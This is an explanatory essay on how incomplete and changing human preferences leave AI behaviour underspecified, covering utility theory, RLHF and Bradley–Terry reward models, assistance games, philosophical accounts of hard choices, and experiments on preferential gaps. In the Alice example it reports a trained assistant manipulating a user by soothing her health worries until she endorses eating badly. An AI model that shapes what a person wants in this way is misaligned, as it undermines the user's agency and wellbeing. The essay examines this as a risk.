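# When one person's preferences do not settle what an AI should do: incomplete and changing preferences

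## What it means to match one person's preferences

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with the values of the people they serve. Engineers need something more exact than "values" to train a machine on, and most have taken it from economics and decision theory, where a person's preferences between options take the place of values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 alignment papers and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 79% neither defined nor described values. The sample is skewed toward preferences because the team gathered papers that cite four well-known works, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, though those four works did much to define the field.

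The simplest case has one AI system and one person. In economics, a principal is someone on whose behalf another person acts, as an employee acts for an employer. Alignment researchers use the word for the person an AI system acts for. Employers use pay and other incentives to bring employees' interests into line with their own, but a robot has no interests of its own, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. On this view, all of the robot's guidance comes from the principal, so it has nothing to fall back on where the principal's preferences give no guidance.

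*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference matching" for the view that an AI system is aligned with a single human principal when it acts to "maximize the satisfaction of the preferences of that human". The paper argues against this view but states it fairly.

### Preferences, utilities and rewards

A preference ranks one option above another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers variously interpret this ranking as a disposition to choose an option, a liking for it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered. These can conflict, as when someone who is trying to quit smoking reaches for a cigarette and enjoys it, but judges that it would have been better not to smoke it. The mathematics of preference is the same under each interpretation, which is convenient for engineers but hides which one they are using.

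A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that four conditions on a person's preferences guarantee that such a function exists. Their options are lotteries, meaning outcomes that come about with stated probabilities. The conditions, or axioms, are these:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
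- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

A person who meets all four chooses as if maximizing expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

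The proof shows how to find the numbers and why this requires completeness. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between, such as a week in Lisbon, is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. If p is 0.7, the week in Lisbon has utility 0.7. This method works only if, at every value of p, the person either prefers one option or is indifferent. If someone prefers the gamble when p is above 0.8, prefers Lisbon when p is below 0.5, and has no view in between, the method does not produce a single number. Philosophers call it a preferential gap when a person neither ranks two options nor finds them equally good. A utility function cannot represent such a gap, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers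 are either equal or one is larger.

Engineers who train AI systems mostly work with a reward function, a rule that gives each situation and action a single number. They add these up to score a whole course of events. If s stands for a situation, a for an action, and T for the number of steps, the utility of the whole is

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T).

A policy is a rule that fixes what the AI does in each situation, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Adding up rewards from separate steps limits which preferences can be represented. For example, a wish to keep one's promises depends on what happened earlier, so the reward at a given step can reflect it only if the description of the situation includes the promise. A utility function over whole histories doesn't have this limit, because the history already includes the promise. Using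 either kind of function assumes that the person's preferences are complete.

### From comparisons to behaviour

Hardly anyone could write down their own reward function, so developers estimate one from people's choices or ratings. This is called reward learning. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they show people pairs of outputs, record which one each person prefers, and use the records to train a reward model that can score any output. Finally, the language model produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

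RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. According to Lambert, preference training covers the rest, which is mostly style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. People probably lack settled rankings most often in these areas.

To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two are related. People are inconsistent, so the usual assumption makes choice a matter of probability. The probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to an exponential of its utility:

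P(c) ∝ exp(β · U(c)).

If the outcomes are uncertain, expected utility takes the place of U(c). The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best. For two options A and B the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [U(A) − U(B)])).

If A is better by one unit, the person picks A about 73% of the time when β = 1 and more than 99% of the time when β = 5. Researchers call the general rule Boltzmann rationality. Its two-option form is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to train reward models. The training process adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

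Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people err in systematic ways, for example by overrating small probabilities, and that random noise is a poor model of such errors. This is a serious objection to the formula as a description of how people choose. But it matters more here that the formula starts from a utility for every option, so anyone who uses it has already assumed that the person's preferences are complete.

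### An AI that is unsure what the person wants

In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell proposes a more careful version of preference matching, in which a machine aims to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are. The machine should learn about these preferences from human behaviour, in which he includes commands, requests, permissions and even inaction. He argues that it is a mistake to build machines that pursue a fixed, known objective, because people can almost never specify their objectives completely and correctly.

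The formal model is the assistance game, which has two players, a human and a robot. In the simplest version the human knows the reward function and the robot does not, though the robot's job is to maximize it. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function the human might have, and revises these probabilities as it watches what the human does. A useful result follows. A robot that is uncertain in this way never has a reason to resist being switched off, since a human reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot's plan was a bad one. (The proof needs assumptions about how well the human chooses.)

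This improves on a machine that is certain of the wrong objective, but it still assumes that a person's preferences are complete. Russell defines a person's objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", and the robot is uncertain about which reward function is the true one. Later versions of the game allow for humans who do not know their own preferences, but as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the approach, a true set of preferences still exists and the human has yet to discover it. The basic game also keeps the reward function fixed. Russell acknowledges this and asks whether the machine should try to help the human of 2022, the human of 2035, or some average over time.

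### Underspecified behaviour

An AI system's behaviour is underspecified when its stated target permits several importantly different actions, or ranks them in conflicting ways, and provides no basis for choosing between them. This excludes trivial choices, such as a shopping assistant choosing between two identical cartons of milk, where either will do.

An AI can sometimes determine what to do even when a person's preferences are incomplete. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) gives an exact test. The AI can take an action if it is acceptable under every complete ranking consistent with the preferences the person does have. Suppose a tenant has not decided whether a short commute matters more than a second bedroom. If the same apartment is best either way, the tenant does not need to decide. A problem arises when no action is acceptable under every ranking.

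Current models often get this wrong. Li and colleagues gave them 4,320 tasks, half of which called for action and half for a question or a change to the constraints. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra made 321 wrong or unreadable decisions, 303 of them on tasks where it should have acted. Anthropic's Claude-5-Sonnet made 551, 468 of them on such tasks. Some of these errors probably resulted from how the tasks described the required answer. On a related set, spelling out the format raised the share of task pairs that GPT-6-Astra decided correctly from 77% to 98%.

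In this benchmark's preference tasks, the designers hid one of the person's comparisons from the model, which can learn it by asking the person. The model is ignorant of a preference the person has, which differs from the case where the person has no preference to report. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) uses a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona to explain that when a choice is hard because there is no preference, data about preferences cannot reveal one.

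Suppose a traveller chooses repeatedly between the two cities while an assistant counts the choices. In one case, the traveller prefers Lisbon by one unit of utility, with β = 1. In the other, the traveller has a preferential gap between the cities and, when forced to choose, picks each about half the time.

| The traveller's situation | After 10 picks | After 1,000 picks | Is there now a ranking to act on? |
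|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers Lisbon, but the assistant lacks this information | About 7 for Lisbon | About 730 for Lisbon | Yes, Lisbon ranks higher |
| Prefers neither city, and does not find them equally good | About 5 for Lisbon | About 500 for Lisbon | No, only a precise record of the picks |

Ten picks are weak evidence of a preference, since a person picking at random would choose Lisbon at least seven times in about 17% of such trials. A thousand picks remove the doubt about the traveller who prefers Lisbon. For the traveller whose preferences have a gap, they predict the next pick very well, but that doesn't help an assistant choose the booking that would satisfy the traveller better.

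Conflict between several people is a different problem from the traveller's, which comes from a gap in one person's preferences. An assistant may know two spouses' complete rankings of holiday destinations, and the spouses may still want to go to different places. The assistant then needs a way to decide how much weight each spouse should get. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat this problem separately, as preference aggregation.

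### Alice and the fast food

A person's later preferences can conflict with their earlier ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily, and tells it to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and help her get fast food.

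The assistant has both instructions in plain words, so it does not obviously lack information. If it obeys the later one, it defeats the whole purpose of the earlier one, which was to let Alice bind herself. If it obeys the earlier one, it overrules an adult about her own dinner. Either choice is consistent with the instruction to satisfy Alice's preferences.

In some cases, what looks like a change in preferences must really be the assistant's ignorance of what the person wanted all along. A defender of preference matching might say this about Alice, who on this view always wanted to be healthy and merely gave in to a craving. Carroll and colleagues continue the story so that her preferences do change. The developers have now trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and in training it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than urging her to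 eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content. In the end she endorses what the assistant did, though she might have found it horrifying at the start. *Constructive Alignment (2026)* draws the general lesson that satisfying a person's expressed preferences doesn't prove that a system respects their agency, because the system may have shaped what they want.

Alignment research has often set such cases aside. Smart and colleagues classed 53% of the papers they reviewed as treating values as static, but this figure is rough because their annotators agreed on that question only about half the time. The assumption does little harm in a short task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a grocery shopper can usually weigh quality against cost. The shopper's preferences will also rarely change before checkout. The assumption is much less safe for an assistant that serves someone for years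 and in every part of life.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace an AI's underspecified behaviour to two features of one person's preferences, which can be incomplete and can change. Incomplete preferences can leave the AI without direction at a single moment, as with the traveller who has no ranking of Lisbon and Barcelona today. Changing preferences can do the same even if they are complete at every moment, because the ranking Alice had when she gave her first instruction contradicts the one she has when she is hungry. Preferences can also be both incomplete and changing, as when a student has no preference between medicine and music and comes to prefer whichever an assistant steers her towards.

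## How missing preferences leave a choice open

A traveller who finds Lisbon and Barcelona equally good and a traveller with a preferential gap both lack a preference between the cities, but they react differently when one option gets slightly better. A cheaper flight to Lisbon makes the first traveller prefer Lisbon, because improving one of two equally good options makes it the better one. The second traveller can be glad of the cheaper flight and still prefer neither city.

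Philosophers use this difference to test for gaps, in what is called the small-improvement test. Ruth Chang (2017) explains it with desserts in *Hard Choices*. A diner finds that apple pie tastes neither better nor worse than lemon sorbet. Whipped cream makes the pie taste better, but the pie with cream still does not taste better than the sorbet. The plain pie and the sorbet therefore cannot have been equally tasty, because anything that tastes better than one of two equally tasty desserts also tastes better than the other. The improvement has to be large enough for the diner to notice, and Chang suggests adding a second dollop if there is any doubt. It also has to be an improvement in taste, since that is what the diner is comparing, so putting a ten-dollar note under the plate would not work as a test.

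Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The standard serious example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his mother. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* applies the test to him: if he learned that he could contribute a little more to the fight than he had thought, he would probably be no closer to a decision. The holiday choice between Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings, has the same structure but lower stakes. A coin toss seems fine for the holiday but wrong for the student, so a helper needs to know more than that the options are incommensurable.

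### A set of utility functions

One utility function cannot represent a gap, but several functions together can. The economist Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok developed the theory further in 2004. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, state its central rule. If U is a set of utility functions, then

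A is at least as good as B if and only if E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every u in U,

where E[u(A)] is the expected utility of A according to the function u. The person prefers A if no function in the set ranks B higher and at least one ranks A higher. If every function gives a tie, the person is indifferent. If one function ranks A higher and another ranks B higher, the person has a gap. With a single function in the set, gaps cannot occur and the ordinary theory returns.

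Truman Bewley proposed a theory related to Aumann's in 1986, with one utility function and a set of probabilities. Nielsen and Rigotti illustrate the difference with someone who cannot choose between two insurance policies. This person may be unsure how likely they are to fall ill, which is Bewley's case, or unsure how much risk they are willing to bear, which is Aumann's. Medical statistics could help them estimate their chance of illness but not decide how much risk to bear.

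In the holiday example, suppose that Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, and that Barcelona scores 5 and 8. (A high cost score means a cheap city.) If w is the weight on cost, then

u(Lisbon) = 8w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 3w

u(Barcelona) = 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w.

The traveller has no exact weight in mind and would accept anything from 0.4 to 0.6, so the set contains one function for each weight in that range.

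| Weight on cost | Barcelona | Lisbon, cost score 8 | Lisbon, cost score 8.5 | Lisbon, cost score 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.75 | 7.25 |
| 0.6 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 7.7 |

At the original scores, Barcelona leads by 0.6 when the weight is 0.4, and Lisbon leads by 0.6 when the weight is 0.6. The functions rank the cities differently, so the traveller has a gap in their preferences. Raising Lisbon's cost score to 8.5 improves Lisbon under every weight, but the gap remains because Barcelona still leads at 0.4. Barcelona loses its lead under every weight only when Lisbon's cost score c satisfies 0.4c + 3 ≥ 6.8, so c must reach 9.5. The traveller prefers Barcelona only once Lisbon's cost score has fallen to 7. The gap therefore runs from 7 to 9.5, whereas a traveller with a fixed weight of 0.5 is indifferent only at a score of exactly 8 and has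 a preference at every other score.

So a large enough improvement closes a gap, and a helper who finds a very good deal on Lisbon can book it without learning more about the traveller. But the sharp ends of the range are artificial, because someone who cannot name an exact weight can hardly say that 0.4 is acceptable and 0.39 is not.

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz interpret each function in the set as representing an ordering that the person may permissibly have. They compare these orderings to a jury inside one person's head. On their interpretation, two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one, and none of the weights is the correct one. Engineers sometimes use very similar mathematics to represent uncertainty about a single correct weight. Gathering data until the range shrinks to a point makes sense only when there is such a weight to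 find.

### More options and more objectives

A wider search can turn up something the traveller clearly prefers, but a new option often just joins the list. Suppose that Porto scores 6.3 for both cost and architecture, which gives it a utility of 6.3 at every weight. It beats Lisbon when the weight on cost is 0.4 and beats Barcelona when the weight is 0.6, so neither city beats it under every function, and the list grows to three. The list gets shorter only if a new option beats something already on it under every function. A city scoring 7 for both cost and architecture would beat all three.

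Adding an objective can bring back an option that had been ruled out. Madrid scores 4 for cost and 6 for architecture, lower than Barcelona on both. The traveller then decides that museums matter too, and would give them between a tenth and a half of the total weight, dividing the rest between cost and architecture as before. Madrid scores 10 for museums and each of the other cities scores 6. Madrid comes last if museums get a tenth of the weight but first if they get half, so it rejoins the list.

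A simple model shows how quickly the list grows. Suppose the traveller accepts any weights at all, so that one city beats another only by being at least as good in every respect, and suppose that the scores are unrelated and never tie. Sort the cities from cheapest to dearest. With two objectives, the k-th city stays on the list only if it has the best architecture of the first k, which has probability 1/k. The expected number of cities that nothing beats is therefore

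1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

or about 3 out of 10 cities and 5 out of 100. Adding a third unrelated objective raises these figures to about 5 out of 10 and 14 out of 100. With more options the list gets longer even though it becomes a smaller share of the total. Objectives that go together, such as cheap hotels and cheap restaurants, lengthen it much less.

Engineers call the options on such a list Pareto optimal, meaning that no available alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. A choice between Pareto optimal options can still be easy. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal, and nobody would hesitate between them. Most people accept a far narrower range of weights than the one in the model, and a helper needs to know that narrower range.

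A coin toss between Lisbon and Barcelona has an expected utility of 6.5 at every weight, because whatever one city loses when the weight changes, the other gains. This is higher than Porto's 6.3, so by the rule above the traveller prefers the coin toss to Porto. This is an odd result of the approach, because the traveller prefers neither Lisbon nor Barcelona to Porto.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) argues that preferences should not behave like this. Its Negative Dominance axiom says that someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that preferences that are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes cannot satisfy both this axiom and von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. It recommends giving up independence, which would also mean giving up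 the set of expected-utility functions. A defender of the set can reply that the coin toss has the better average under whichever acceptable weight the traveller settles on. But a traveller who ends up in Lisbon could fairly ask why the helper passed over Porto.

### Why some choices are hard

The set of functions describes gaps in a person's preferences but does not explain why they exist. The simplest explanation is that a true ranking exists and the person does not know it. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes asking whether the choice would still be hard if the person knew everything relevant to it, including what matters and how much. Choosing between two stocks would become easy for someone who knew their future returns. Sartre's student seems different. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, he would still find the choice hard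 even if he could predict exactly what he would contribute to the fight and how much better off his mother would be if he stayed.

A believer in the ignorance explanation can answer that the student still doesn't know how much each of these things matters. Chang replies with choices in which the person's own judgement settles the truth. A diner deciding which dessert tastes better to them right now has little left to be ignorant of. Her more serious case is a patient who must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches and asks which would hurt more. People can be wrong about their own tastes and pains, especially future ones, so this reply does not refute the ignorance explanation for every case, but it does make it implausible that all hard choices have a hidden answer. A helper who suspects ignorance should ask questions, collect facts or arrange a trial, and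 should not toss a coin while there is still an easy way to find out.

The lack of a common unit is not a good explanation either. Nobody can say how many slices of apple pie are worth a lifetime's achievement, but as Chang notes, it is easy to say which is better.

The philosopher John Broome explains hard choices by vagueness. Just as there is no sharp line between bald people and everyone else, there may be no exact price at which Lisbon becomes better than Barcelona. On a common account of vagueness, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is one way of making "better" precise, and Lisbon is definitely better only if it is better on all of them. This weakens the small-improvement test, which starts from the premise that neither city is better. If "better" is vague, that premise is not definitely true.

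Chang objects that if it is indeterminate what a person should do, they may decide however they like, so the choice was never really hard. This objection has force for Sartre's student but very little for the choice of holiday. If Broome is right, a helper may pick any weight within the vague range and act on it, as long as it does not present the result as what the person preferred all along.

Joseph Raz thinks hard choices involve incomparable options, meaning that no comparison between them holds at all, but a person can still choose sensibly. If someone's reasons for having a pear and for having a banana are incomparable, and they simply want the pear, Raz thinks wanting it makes choosing it rational without making the pear better. Chang answers that if the want is relevant, it should have counted from the start, and the pear was better all along. If the want is irrelevant, considering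 it changes the question. Her argument is not decisive, because people often let a whim decide between two films without thinking that it makes one of them a better film. If Raz is right, a helper cannot work out the answer by studying the options more closely, and will have to ask what the person wants or wait until they want something.

Chang's own explanation is parity, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. She describes the difference in value between two options as having a size and sometimes a direction. When one option is better, the difference is greater than zero and points towards that option. When the options are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference is greater than zero but has no direction. Options tend to be on a par when they are about as good as each other overall but good in very different ways, like a legal career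 that brings financial security and a philosophical career that brings intellectual excitement. Two options that are each on a par with a third need not be on a par with each other. Pie with cream and plain pie can both be on a par with sorbet, although pie with cream is better than plain pie.

Chang believes that someone whose options are on a par can create a new reason by committing to one of them. A person who commits to intellectual excitement may then have most reason to become a philosopher, although they did not before. They can also drift, taking the easiest path or the one that will please their parents. Chang considers drifting rational but choosing a career by coin toss irrational, and it is hard to see why drifting is so much better. If she is right about commitment, a helper who decides for someone takes away their chance to commit. Chang has therefore proposed that machines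 stop at hard choices and wait for a human.

Incomparability and parity predict the same result in the small-improvement test, so choices alone cannot show which is correct. In practice, the two views differ mostly over whether it is acceptable to pick arbitrarily. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* regards a coin toss between Lisbon and Barcelona as entirely appropriate, and says that Chang would still find something wrong with it. For a helper, the stakes are probably a better guide than the theory. For a holiday, little is lost by picking arbitrarily, even if Chang is right.

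### Looking for gaps in the laboratory

Gaps in real people's preferences are hard to detect because most experiments make people choose, and a person with a gap will still choose something. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, addressed this problem with what amounts to a small-improvement test. Participants picked red or black and could win €15 if a ball of that colour was drawn from an urn. Urn B contained 100 balls in unknown proportions that stayed the same throughout. Urn A had known proportions, which went from all red to all black over 21 decisions, five balls at a time. For each decision, participants could choose an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a random device chose for them with equal chances.

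Someone who is truly indifferent when Urn A has 45 winning balls should prefer Urn A when it has 50. Standard theories of complete preferences therefore predict that a participant will answer "indifferent" at most once. About half the participants gave that answer repeatedly. Almost nobody did so in a companion experiment that compared known odds with a sure payment, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

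People with complete preferences might also give this answer repeatedly because they like the random device, which spreads their risk across the two urns. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, designed a further task to separate the two explanations. Among the participants who gave this answer repeatedly, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked randomizing, while the rest fitted both descriptions. This considerably reduces the estimate, to roughly a quarter of all participants showing clear evidence of gaps.

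Nielsen and Rigotti asked people directly about gaps in their preferences. In their main sample, 639 people online compared pairs of gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it was not. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them equally, or say they did not know how they ranked them. To encourage honest answers, the researchers used each person's rankings to predict which gamble that person would prefer in a question they had not seen, and based payments on the prediction. The researchers left "don't know" answers out of the prediction, so participants had a reason to give that answer when a guess might mislead it.

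Of these participants, 39% said at least once that they did not know. They rarely said it, however, in only about 3% of all comparisons. Several checks suggest that they did not mean indifference:

- When the two gambles were identical, 93% said they ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know.
- "Don't know" answers concerned gambles that were further apart. With the $14-or-$2 gamble as the reference, the average distance between the pairs of payoffs was 9.2 for "don't know" and 6.0 for "the same".
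- Among people who used the "don't know" answer, 75% explained that they had not known which gamble they preferred.
- "Don't know" answers took longest, at 10.5 seconds on average against 9.7 for "the same" and 8.8 for a preference, though these differences are statistically weak.

The distances fit Chang's idea that hard choices involve options that are good in very different ways. But someone who has a ranking and cannot find it would also say "I don't know how I rank them", so the experiment distinguishes missing preferences from indifference better than from ignorance of one's own preferences. It does show that not knowing the odds was not the main cause of these answers. When the researchers told new participants the exact probabilities, 37% still said at least once that they did not know.

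The same people also compared the same gambles without the options "the same" and "don't know", and their choices became less consistent. Circular rankings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, made up 4.0% of forced choices, compared with 1.7% when people could decline to choose and the researchers counted only clear preferences. When forced to choose, people reversed 14% of the clear preferences they had stated. These reversals were most common on the pairs where other people answered "don't know", with correlations of about 0.8.

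Nielsen and Rigotti consider whether such reversals reveal gaps that people are unaware of. If every reversal counts as a gap, 98% of participants have incomplete preferences. That figure is weak evidence, because ordinary slips could produce most of it. Someone with a 5% chance of slipping on each of 45 choices has about a 90% chance of at least one reversal. The correlations are better evidence, since purely random slips would not cluster on the pairs that other people find difficult.

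Estimates depend heavily on the method. In the earlier experiments that Nielsen and Rigotti review, the share of people showing some kind of indecision runs from about 10% to 87%. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes how people can express systematically different preferences about the same options when asked to choose between them than when asked to match them, which means adjusting one option until it is as good as the other. One would expect such differences if people have gaps in their preferences. If asked what cost score would make Lisbon as good as Barcelona, the traveller above could reasonably give any number from 7 to 9.5, and a small hint might change the answer.

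Indifference is also common, so researchers cannot treat every missing preference as a gap. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximizing a utility function that had at least one real tie, and typically more than three.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets when some of the odds were unknown. Only 20 were perfectly consistent with maximizing some utility function, but for at least 68% of people, the inconsistencies amounted to less than a tenth of the budget. Participants were also as consistent as people in a matching experiment where all the odds were known. These results give some support to the view that people's preferences are complete, but they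 don't rule out gaps. People had to choose something every time, and a person with many gaps would look just as consistent if they filled them by habit, for example by always splitting the money evenly.

*Difficult Decisions* reports an experiment with less favourable results for completeness. Even very general theories of complete preferences could explain only some of the possible patterns of choice in the experiment, and choices that did not fit the standard theory of expected utility with personal probabilities usually did not fit these general theories either. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, develop a way to test from aggregate data whether everyone's preferences are complete, and apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

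Most of the laboratory evidence concerns small sums of money, where people have the least reason to be unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti made some gambles complicated and hid some of the payoffs, the share of people who said at least once that they did not know rose from 39% to 76%. Part of that increase must have come from the hidden payoffs rather than incomplete preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti still expect more incompleteness in choices between options that differ in many ways, such as cities or careers.

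## What reward learning does with missing preferences

Developers who collect comparisons to train a language model generally ask people to pick one of two answers and give them no way to say that they cannot compare the two. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call this procedure "flawed from the start" in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The data do not distinguish a pick made despite a preferential gap from one that reflects a preference.

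Some recorded answers clearly don't reflect a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One person gave the same exchange, a greeting and a polite reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and judged that in 25 of them the content offered no basis for a stable preference. They selected these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the proportion doesn't apply to ratings in general. They also accept that people often have real preferences when one answer is clearly better.

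The rater in the greeting example had almost nothing to weigh up, unlike Sartre's student. But in both cases developers get an answer where there was no preference, and their usual models cannot detect this. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks an answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it. They object that models that explain choice as utility plus random noise, such as Bradley–Terry, treat answers with no preference behind them in the same way.

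### From a gap to a firm choice

The Bradley–Terry formula also runs backwards, from choices to scores. If a person picks one option over another with probability p, and β is 1, the difference between the scores is

ln(p / (1 − p)).

The traveller has a gap between Lisbon and Barcelona, and Lisbon+ is the same trip to Lisbon with a cheaper flight. When forced to choose, the traveller picks Lisbon over Barcelona 50% of the time, which gives a score difference of ln 1, or 0. The traveller picks Lisbon+ over Lisbon 90% of the time, and the other 10% are slips, so the score difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. The reward model therefore scores Barcelona and Lisbon at 0 and Lisbon+ at 2.2, and predicts that the traveller will pick Lisbon+ over Barcelona 90% of the time. But a gap can remain after a small improvement to one option, so the traveller may still pick Lisbon+ over Barcelona only about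 50% of the time.

The developers could collect the missing comparison. Suppose they gather equal numbers of all three comparisons, and the traveller picks Lisbon+ over Barcelona half the time. No three scores can fit these answers exactly. The best fit puts Lisbon+ at about 0.58, Barcelona at 0 and Lisbon at −0.58.

| Comparison | The traveller's picks | Prediction from the first two comparisons | Prediction from all three |
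|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon over Barcelona | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| Lisbon+ over Lisbon | 90% | 90% | 76% |
| Lisbon+ over Barcelona | 50% | 90% | 64% |

The new data improve the third prediction but worsen the other two. The model now underestimates the traveller's real preference for the cheaper flight, and collecting more answers of the same kind would not correct this.

Optimization then turns a lead in the scores into a firm choice. A system that maximizes the score picks Lisbon+ over Barcelona every time, whether the model predicts 90% or 64%. Sun and Shen (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to get the order of the options right, because stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't change which option comes first. This works well when the order reflects the person's actual preferences. Here, part of the order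 comes only from the model, and the optimizer acts on that part just as it does on the rest.

Developers usually soften the optimization with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, the penalty is part of the score. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, give the formula, which in slightly different notation is

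score(y) = τ · [ln π(y) − ln π₀(y)].

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π₀(y) is that probability before training, and τ is the strength of the penalty. If the model starts out equally likely to recommend Lisbon+ and Barcelona, a lead of ln 9 makes the final odds 9 to the power 1/τ. The odds are 9 to 1 when τ = 1 and 81 to 1 when τ = 0.5. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which trained a model on people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, used τ = 0.1, which would make the odds about 3.5 billion to 1. Real training runs rarely fit their data this closely, so actual odds are much less extreme, but a small τ still exaggerates the lead.

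A defender of reward learning can reply that the traveller has no reason to complain, since Lisbon+ is an acceptable holiday, and for a single booking that seems right. The reply is less convincing if the assistant plans every holiday this way and never mentions Barcelona, and much less convincing if it gives Sartre's student firm advice because of a minor improvement to one option. The assistant also cannot warn anyone that the choice was open, because its scores do not include that information.

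### One choice, three histories

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that engineers cannot find the gap afterwards by examining the choices or the trained system. Suppose someone chooses Lisbon over another city. The recorded choice is the same whether they preferred Lisbon all along, found the two cities incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or started without a preference and formed one while deciding. An assistant should draw different lessons from these histories. An arbitrary pick is no guide to the next holiday, but a newly formed preference may be a good one, even if it is a poor guide to what the person wanted last year.

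The paper goes further, claiming that behaviour alone can never clearly distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from equality or uncertainty. This is too strong for equality, because someone who found Lisbon and Barcelona equally good would not answer 50%, 90% and 50% in the three comparisons above. The small-improvement test relies on this fact. The claim is more plausible for uncertainty, since a traveller who has a ranking but is unsure what it is could easily give those answers.

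Engineers have two standard methods for making a system pursue several objectives, and the paper finds that neither can identify a gap in a person's preferences. One method is to add the objectives up with weights. Self-driving cars choose a path this way, combining safety, comfort and progress into a single score, with weights that engineers set by trying out test scenarios. A weighted sum is a single utility function, so it cannot represent a gap.

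The other method, Pareto optimization, lists the Pareto optimal options. If a shopper is choosing between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, both bundles are on the list because each has more of one fruit. The list depends only on the amounts of fruit, so it is the same whether the shopper prefers the first bundle, is indifferent, or has a gap.

A third idea is to measure entropy, which is how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over the options. A 50–50 split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has about 0.47. According to the paper, an even split can come from missing information or equally good options as well as from a hard choice. Entropy can also be low when the choice is hard. In the holiday example, after optimization with τ = 0.1, the assistant is almost certain to recommend Lisbon+ over Barcelona, so its entropy is close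 to zero even though the traveller's gap is as wide as before.

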